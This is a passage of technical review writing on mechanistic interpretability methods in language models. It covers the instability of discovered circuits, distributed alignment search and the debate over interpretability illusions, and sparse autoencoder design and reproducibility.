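Averaging over prompts can hide variation in the same way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact edge effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to real differences between prompts.

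The average can still be reliable despite this variation. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Circuits are more fragile than their scores because a small change in score can move an edge across the cut-off, adding it to the circuit or removing it.

Méloux and colleagues measured this fragility by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeating the search with EAP-IG. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The average was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrases (0.799). The researchers take this as a sign that the general mechanism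 is more robust than its individual edges, though it is odd that new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the search settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap between one variant's circuit for the name task and the median circuit was only 0.071. The circuits in that comparison had at most 12 edges each, and most disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about the model.

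Some variation between prompts is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, which needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the attention score into contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction that the head reads. It removes the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then does the same for the earlier heads that produced the removed contributions. The traced edges are causes of attention, and the method does not trace what led an MLP to write its contribution.

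In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name task fell into two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first name in the prompt ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") or the second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). Pythia-160m's circuits instead formed smaller clusters based on the wording of the sentence.

A name mover head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small works in both kinds of prompt but receives different signals in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the answer comes first, the name mover head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples of text that activated each signal, so they are suggestive, but the signals differ however they are described.

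A circuit averaged over both kinds of prompt would include the layer 9 head but could merge two different ways of guiding it into one. Franco and colleagues found the same pattern in the multilingual model mGPT, where English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used shared components but partly different signals.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can also differ while computing the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The rule is always the same, so they could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

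They used four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three independent datasets in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were also larger. Comparing structure alone would suggest that the models have specialised machinery for rare and common words.

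However, the gaps in overlap were small. In Pythia-1.4b, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search. The researchers then took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. This improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on that band.

The shared edges matter more, but the result depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to count as shared. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b and 71% in Pythia-70m. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the edges found in all five can leave out necessary connections because ACDC selects different substitutes in different runs.

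Complete circuits were not always fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A second task, subject-verb agreement, supports their explanation, since circuits for rarer subjects were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Band-specific edges transferred well in this task too.

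The researchers also swapped residual states between bands at the last token. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time at the best layer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the best layer in two of those models was the last or second-to-last, where the state already contains most of the answer.

The way researchers score a circuit can also hide differences. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges intact. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, which restores many connections the search had removed. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% with edge-level evaluation and 85 percentage points higher with source-level evaluation. A high source-level score therefore supports a claim about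 a set of components, but not about the connections between them.

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the same tests could detect real specialisation by training ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads after the first layer and the memorised rule on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can detect clear specialisation in a small model, but they could still miss subtler specialisation in a pretrained one.

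In this study, ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so a circuit could transfer between bands even if the bands used the same edge at different positions. An approximate check of individual positions found small but reliable differences between bands. The study also did not examine features inside a component, the level at which Franco and colleagues found different signals reaching the same head.

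The same circuit can also take effect at different depths for different words, which a diagram of its edges does not show. In logit lens measurements, the models settled on their final prediction 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. The prediction also settled later for rare words with the tuned lens.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether an exhaustive search would remove the problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR with perfect accuracy.

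They next interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even perfect causal alignment did not identify a single algorithm or location.

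The raw counts probably overstate the ambiguity. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove these, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

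Larger networks had more valid explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so these trends do not predict how ambiguous their circuits are. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

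The Pythia results suggest that at least some of the variation remains. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources: noise in the search, several subgraphs that work equally well, and several independent pathways in the model itself. Their evidence directly supports the first two and is consistent with the third, but does not establish it. The number of different circuits found therefore does not show how many mechanisms the model has.

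Ablation doesn't show whether the circuits are independent either. Removing a discovered circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, so each of these contained something necessary. But the circuits overlap, so removing one also removes much of what the others depend on. To show that a model has two independent pathways, researchers would have to disable each in turn and find that the other still works, allowing for the self-repair described earlier.

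For some purposes, it may not matter which valid circuit a researcher finds. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. The choice of circuit matters more for claims about where and when the model computes something. In the earlier OR case, a circuit through A has the answer at layer 10 and one through B has it at layer 20. Each is evidence that its route is sufficient, but neither justifies calling its layer *the* location of the computation. An edge that recurs across searches is a better candidate for a fixed part of the mechanism. In the Pythia study, 57–82% of the edges common to all conditions appeared in all three runs, compared with 1% of those specific to one band.

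## Interventions on directions within a layer

Most circuit searches treat an attention head or MLP block as the smallest unit, although the same head can carry different signals on different prompts. To isolate one signal, a researcher has to replace part of an activation and leave the rest unchanged. A variable may span many neurons, each of which also helps encode something else, so replacing individual neurons may not isolate it.

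Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose a researcher wants to change the first bit to 1 during the run on (0, 1), which should make the answer "true". Copying *h*₁ from the run on (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Neither neuron alone holds the first bit, but the combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ always equals *x*₁. Setting only this combination to 1 raises the total to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

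### Patching and learning a direction

A direction in activation space is a unit vector *v*. To patch along it, the researcher takes a base run, measures how far its activation extends along *v*, and substitutes the value from a source run:

*h*(patched) = *h*(base) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base)) *v*

The activation's components perpendicular to *v* keep their values from the base run. For a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher makes the same replacement along each of the perpendicular unit vectors that span it. If *v* carries only one variable, the patch shows the effect of that variable alone, which is the finest causal resolution.

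Researchers rarely know *v* in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. Each training example has a base input, a source input and the answer the algorithm would give for the base input if one of its variables were set to the value that variable takes for the source input.

The method multiplies the source and base activations by a rotation matrix, copies the first *k* coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the targets as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the target answer.

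The researcher chooses the layer, the token position and the subspace size *k*, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns *k* along with the subspace. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables. The search returns a best subspace at any site, so a claim about where a variable is located depends on how the scores compare between sites.

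Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of objects and classify whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. When the network had 16 neurons per layer, the subspaces DAS found for the two within-pair comparisons scored 1.00 in layer 1, 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 (chance) in layer 3. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 in layer 1. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

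A perfect score does not prove that the network has computed the variable being tested. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace at layer 9 for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Swapping this subspace between inputs had the predicted effect every time. However, a second rotation split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model could work out the relation from these identities, so the result does not show that it had already done so by layer 9.

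### A pathway that is normally inactive

A direction can also pass the test when the network does not use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens, which can be shown in two dimensions. Suppose two runs have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. The output is 0 in both runs, so replacing one run's whole activation with the other's does not change it.

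Now patch the first run along *v* = (1, 1)/√2, with the second run as the source. The projections onto *v* are 1/√2 for the base and −1/√2 for the source, so the difference is −√2:

*h*(patched) = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output changes from 0 to −1, although the second coordinate was 0 in both runs. The first coordinate is *disconnected*, because it differs between the runs but cannot affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it can affect the output but does not vary between the runs. Patching along the sum of the two coordinate directions changes the second coordinate because the first differs between the runs.

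In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task to find a direction for whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They trained one direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. A 100% drop in the logit difference closes the average gap between the two names' logits.

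| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Model picks the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the MLP's output depends on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation along the single direction has a large effect, but replacing the activations of every neuron has almost none. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream has no such mismatch, and Makelov and colleagues conclude from further tests that the model uses it.

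The same mechanism may help explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction roughly corresponds to a ROME-style change to one weight matrix. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that does not store the fact.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in MLPs but deny that they are illusions. Their main objection is to the test of removing the disconnected part, which they apply to a toy network from the original paper. The network has hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and output 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The third neuron carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a genuine direction. The part of it that affects the output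 is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

That calculation leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to a unit vector. Rescaling removes the mismatch, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the mismatch worse. With *x* = 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although it does detect the problem in the two-dimensional example.

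Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2% in the table as a null result. They point out that lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50% without changing any answer. In their paper, Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by arguing that circuits often distribute a signal across several components, and that three components with this much effect would reverse the answer. Counting only changed answers does hide partial contributions, as in the earlier example of patching windows of layers.

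In a related experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. This is a clearer flaw, because the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones.

DAS gave fairly precise timing for name order in GPT-2 small. A direction in the residual stream scored about 11% just before layer 8 and 69% just after it, and one at the output of that layer's attention block scored 48%. Most of the usable information therefore seems to arrive through attention in layer 8. Each head scored 0% alone, perhaps because no single head supplies enough information to change the answer.

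Researchers still disagree about what counts as a pathway the model uses. The two-dimensional example has an equally valid description in rotated coordinates, *u* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *w* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2, with output (*u* + *w*)/√2. Both coordinates differ between the two runs and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. On this description, the patch along *u* reveals one of two active pathways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a perfectly balanced pair. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the geometry of distributed representations. Patching results alone cannot settle the disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same outputs.

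### When the map can be any function

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Nothing in the idea of matching a network to an algorithm requires this limit, and models may encode some variables nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the rotation becomes any invertible function of a layer's activations. Their argument has five premises:

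1. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. They prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, provided that activations are exact real numbers. Real computers round them.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.
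4. The network is large enough to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, for all swaps between values that real inputs can produce. In outline, premise 2 means that each activation identifies its input, so the map can calculate any variable of the algorithm and place it in its own coordinate. A swap then creates a combination that may not correspond to any real input. By premise 3, the map can send this combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map works much like a lookup table, and it performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

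This also makes claims about location uninformative, because the proof works for any assignment of variables to layers that keeps them in order. A perfect match at layer 10 therefore does not rule out layer 20. The nonlinear probe that computes XOR itself has the same problem, but here an intervention appears to confirm the result.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to train some. On the task with two pairs of objects, scores no longer fell at deeper layers when they used a nonlinear map. That fall had been the evidence that the comparisons are in layer 1. On the name task, a nonlinear map reached 100% even in Pythia models with random weights, while linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. However, the nonlinear maps scored poorly on test sentences with names that were absent from training, which suggests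 that they had learned facts about particular names.

### Restrictions that restore content

A high score under intervention does not by itself show where a variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows formally that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement indicating where each variable is represented. To claim a location, a researcher needs an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of the network, and limits on how that block may be constructed.

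Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. This excludes the lookup table, but only by assuming that the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is independent reason to believe that assumption. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

Even linear maps can join unrelated directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. They prove that rotations alone can also join unrelated directions, under stricter conditions.

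In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map seemed to find the carry in two-digit addition at layer 20. Changing the carry moved the answer by ten, as the schoolbook method predicts, but training could also produce maps that used the carry to move the answer by other amounts. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated, but more likely the map connected a readable carry to a separate direction that shifts the answer.

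Plotting the activations helped distinguish these cases from a real variable. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

Location claims are therefore more credible if the map is simple, transfers to inputs with new words, and fails on nonsense variables and untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues tested their own method, DAS, on untrained networks. It could not raise the score above chance in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

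Replacing a whole residual state requires no training, so a researcher cannot tune the patch to produce the expected effect. But patching a unit finer than a neuron or head generally requires a learned map. A single direction in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,095 free parameters, and a nonlinear map can have many more. The more flexible the map is, the less a successful patch shows about what the model itself computes at that site.

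## Sparse autoencoders: dictionary size and token-by-token encoding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a large sample of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. Unlike distributed alignment search, it doesn't need a hypothesis about which variable to look for. The directions are finer than a layer or a head, but how fine depends on choices researchers make before training.

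### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *x*, such as the residual state at one layer and token, into a long list *f* of mostly zero values, then rebuilds the activation from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as:

*f* = *σ*(*W*(enc) *x* + *b*(enc))

*x̂* = *W*(dec) *f* + *b*(dec)

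Each entry of *f* is the strength of one latent. Each row of the encoder matrix *W*(enc) measures how well *x* matches one latent, and the bias *b*(enc) shifts the level at which the latent switches on. The function *σ* sets negative values to zero. A latent with a strength above zero is active, or "fires". Each column of the decoder matrix *W*(dec) is one latent's direction. To produce the reconstruction *x̂*, the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and sums the results, along with a constant vector *b*(dec).

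Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*) + *αL*(aux)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises latent activity. Some versions add the third term, for example to revive latents that have stopped firing. Without pressure towards sparsity, the autoencoder could spread each activation over hundreds of latents, none of which would necessarily have a specific meaning.

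The original penalty *S*, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths, and as a side effect it makes them too small. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents for each token. BatchTopK limits the average number of latents per token across a batch to *k*, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

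### How researchers set the grain

The dictionary size is the number of latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The table shows four of them.

| Dictionary size | Latents active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

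The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest but activates only slightly more of them per token. The average latent therefore fires on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest. Larger dictionaries are finer-grained because each latent covers fewer cases.

The sparsity setting controls how many latents describe each token. Researchers also have to choose a layer, because a standard autoencoder encodes activations from only one. To follow a property through the network, they have to train an autoencoder at every layer and then decide which latents correspond across layers.

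### Splitting, absorption and composition

A larger dictionary can split one latent into several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, which split into three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, for digits and for encoded ASCII text. If the larger dictionary has no latent for base64 in general, it represents that category only through what the three latents' directions have in common.

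In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs that fit it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model of children's stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, a separate latent for "Lily" appeared, and the general latent stopped firing on that name. This change lowers the loss because the "Lily" latent's direction can include everything the general latent would have contributed, so the autoencoder needs one active latent instead of two.

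Absorption can also distort timing. If a story opens with "Lily" and continues with "she", the general latent first fires at "she", although the model may have treated the character as female from the first word.

*Feature composition* merges independent properties into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only the "blue square" latent. The second solution is sparser, so it has a lower loss, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

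### Incomplete and divisible latents

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features, a single complete list of units that cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error tends to fall if a latent adds new information, and rises if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because it is then counted twice. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted fairly well whether the error would fall or rise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. Adding all 657 reduced the error by almost 10%, about half the improvement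 from using the larger dictionary.

One of the new latents fires on "make sure" and has no close equivalent in the smallest dictionary. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether, besides describing other information more coarsely.

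For the second test, the researchers trained another autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to describe each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

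This is good evidence that many latents share interpretable parts, and it counts against treating "Einstein" as an indivisible unit. The evidence that latents are only combinations of those parts is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-latents may not be basic either, since the meta-SAE is under the same pressure to merge properties. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether language models have basic units, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task.

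### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep coarse and fine latents in one dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from several nested sets of latents:

*L* = Σ ‖*x* − *x̂*(*m*)‖² + *αL*(aux), summed over the chosen sizes *m*

where *x̂*(*m*) uses only the first *m* latents. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the "Lily" latent comes late in the list, the first 2,048 latents still have to reconstruct "Lily" without it. The general latent for female words therefore has a reason to keep firing.

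The absorption test uses probes to find how the model encodes a token's first letter. It then measures how often the latent for that letter fails to fire because a latent for a specific token fires in its place. The table compares autoencoders with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
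| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large and reconstruction is only slightly worse, although training took about 50% longer. First letters are an unusually clean hierarchy, since every token that starts with a given letter belongs to one category. But the benefit isn't confined to spelling, because the Matryoshka version also did better in tests that removed chosen concepts by ablating latents. The researcher still chooses the nested sizes, which determine how many levels of detail there are and roughly how general each one is.

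### What the reconstruction misses

The difference between *x* and *x̂* is what the dictionary failed to capture. In the comparison above, this was 28–30% of the variance. Researchers often judge how much the missing part matters by replacing *x* with *x̂* and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. In Leask and colleagues' study, the largest dictionary avoided 98.0% of the damage that replacing the activation with zeros would cause. But zeroing a whole layer's residual stream is so destructive that even the 768-latent dictionary, whose error was more than twice as large, scored 91.5%.

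*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which much of the reconstruction error was linearly predictable from the activation *x*, so the error isn't just noise. A probe may still be able to read a property from *x* even if no latent fires for it.

### Variation between training runs

Two autoencoders can also learn different latents when only the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of separately trained TopK autoencoders one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the corresponding vectors of the same latent in the other autoencoder. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared in a 32,768-latent dictionary for Pythia-160m, and 30% in a dictionary of about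 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average Pythia dictionary appeared in no other run. Some of these latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so an interpretable latent may be absent from another run.

Larger dictionaries and higher values of *k* reduced the overlap, while longer training and an L1 penalty increased it. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty and compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. This helps explain why they found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

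Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. The researchers then removed random samples of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate. Removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

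Training failure does not fully explain unstable latents. Any pair of perpendicular directions in a plane describes that plane equally well, so two runs could find the same plane and divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. A classifier they trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in another, which suggests that these directions lie in a similar region each time. That region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, so it does little to narrow down the location of any one property.

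Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in every run either. They trained a 65,000-latent Matryoshka autoencoder in seven successive cycles. After each cycle, they kept the latents with the largest estimated effect on next-token loss and restarted the rest. The last two cycles selected the same 197 latents. This is limited evidence of stability because they copied the encoder vectors of the selected latents into the next cycle and froze them. The 197 latents stayed useful when the other latents changed, but the last cycle did not have to rediscover them.

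### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on ten models and found that the most important latents were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They defined a latent's importance as the rise in next-token loss when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. In the five most affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match.

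The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take at certain tokens, often the first. Because of them, one direction, the first principal component, accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of the models tested.

This makes latents unstable. Suppose, for example, that this component of an activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and strengths of 8.33 also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so with a budget of 64 both solutions have the same loss, and another seed may find a different pair. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, since its strength is 10 and the pair's strengths add up to 16.7.

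The example also shows why ablation exaggerates the importance of such latents. Removing the first of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), which puts a large value in a coordinate that should be zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Most of the measured importance therefore came from breaking the cancellation, so it is weak evidence of what the latent represents.

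Reconstruction scores can also be misleading when one direction accounts for most of the variance. If 99% of the variance lies along one direction and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly but only half of the remaining variance, it still explains 99.5% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

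To remedy this, Delisle and Tan remove this direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models with the reversed ranking, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss had a similar effect in GPT-2, raising the share from 6.4% to 94.9%.

The problem depends on the model and the layer. It was absent in two Gemma models and at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance. Some public dictionaries largely avoid it because their developers rescale the activations first. The problem explains only a small part of the variation between seeds, since the share of all latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68% after the correction.

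These results conflict less with Gerasimov and colleagues' than they seem to. The latents that reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and across the whole dictionary Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents were slightly more reproducible. The practical risk is greatest for researchers who rank latents by ablation and study only the top few.

### Treating each token separately

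The equations at the start of this section contain only one token's activation. Attention has already moved information from earlier tokens into that activation, but the autoencoder doesn't compare it with neighboring activations. Shuffling all the token activations in the training data would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a statistical assumption. The loss for a text is a sum over tokens, and minimising a sum is equivalent to maximising a product of exponentials. The sparsity term therefore acts like a prior belief about the latents at tokens 1 to *T*:

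*P*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₜ) ∝ exp(−*λS*(*f*₁)) × … × exp(−*λS*(*f*ₜ))

(with *t* = *T*). Factoring the probability this way assumes that the tokens are independent and that the expected sparsity is the same at token 500 as at token 5.

Activations in real models don't fit either assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, grows as the text goes on. They also projected each activation onto the space spanned by up to 500 earlier ones, which accounted for up to 80% of its variance. This figure includes variance from anything the tokens share, including directions common to all text, so it is an upper estimate of how much the particular passage determines.

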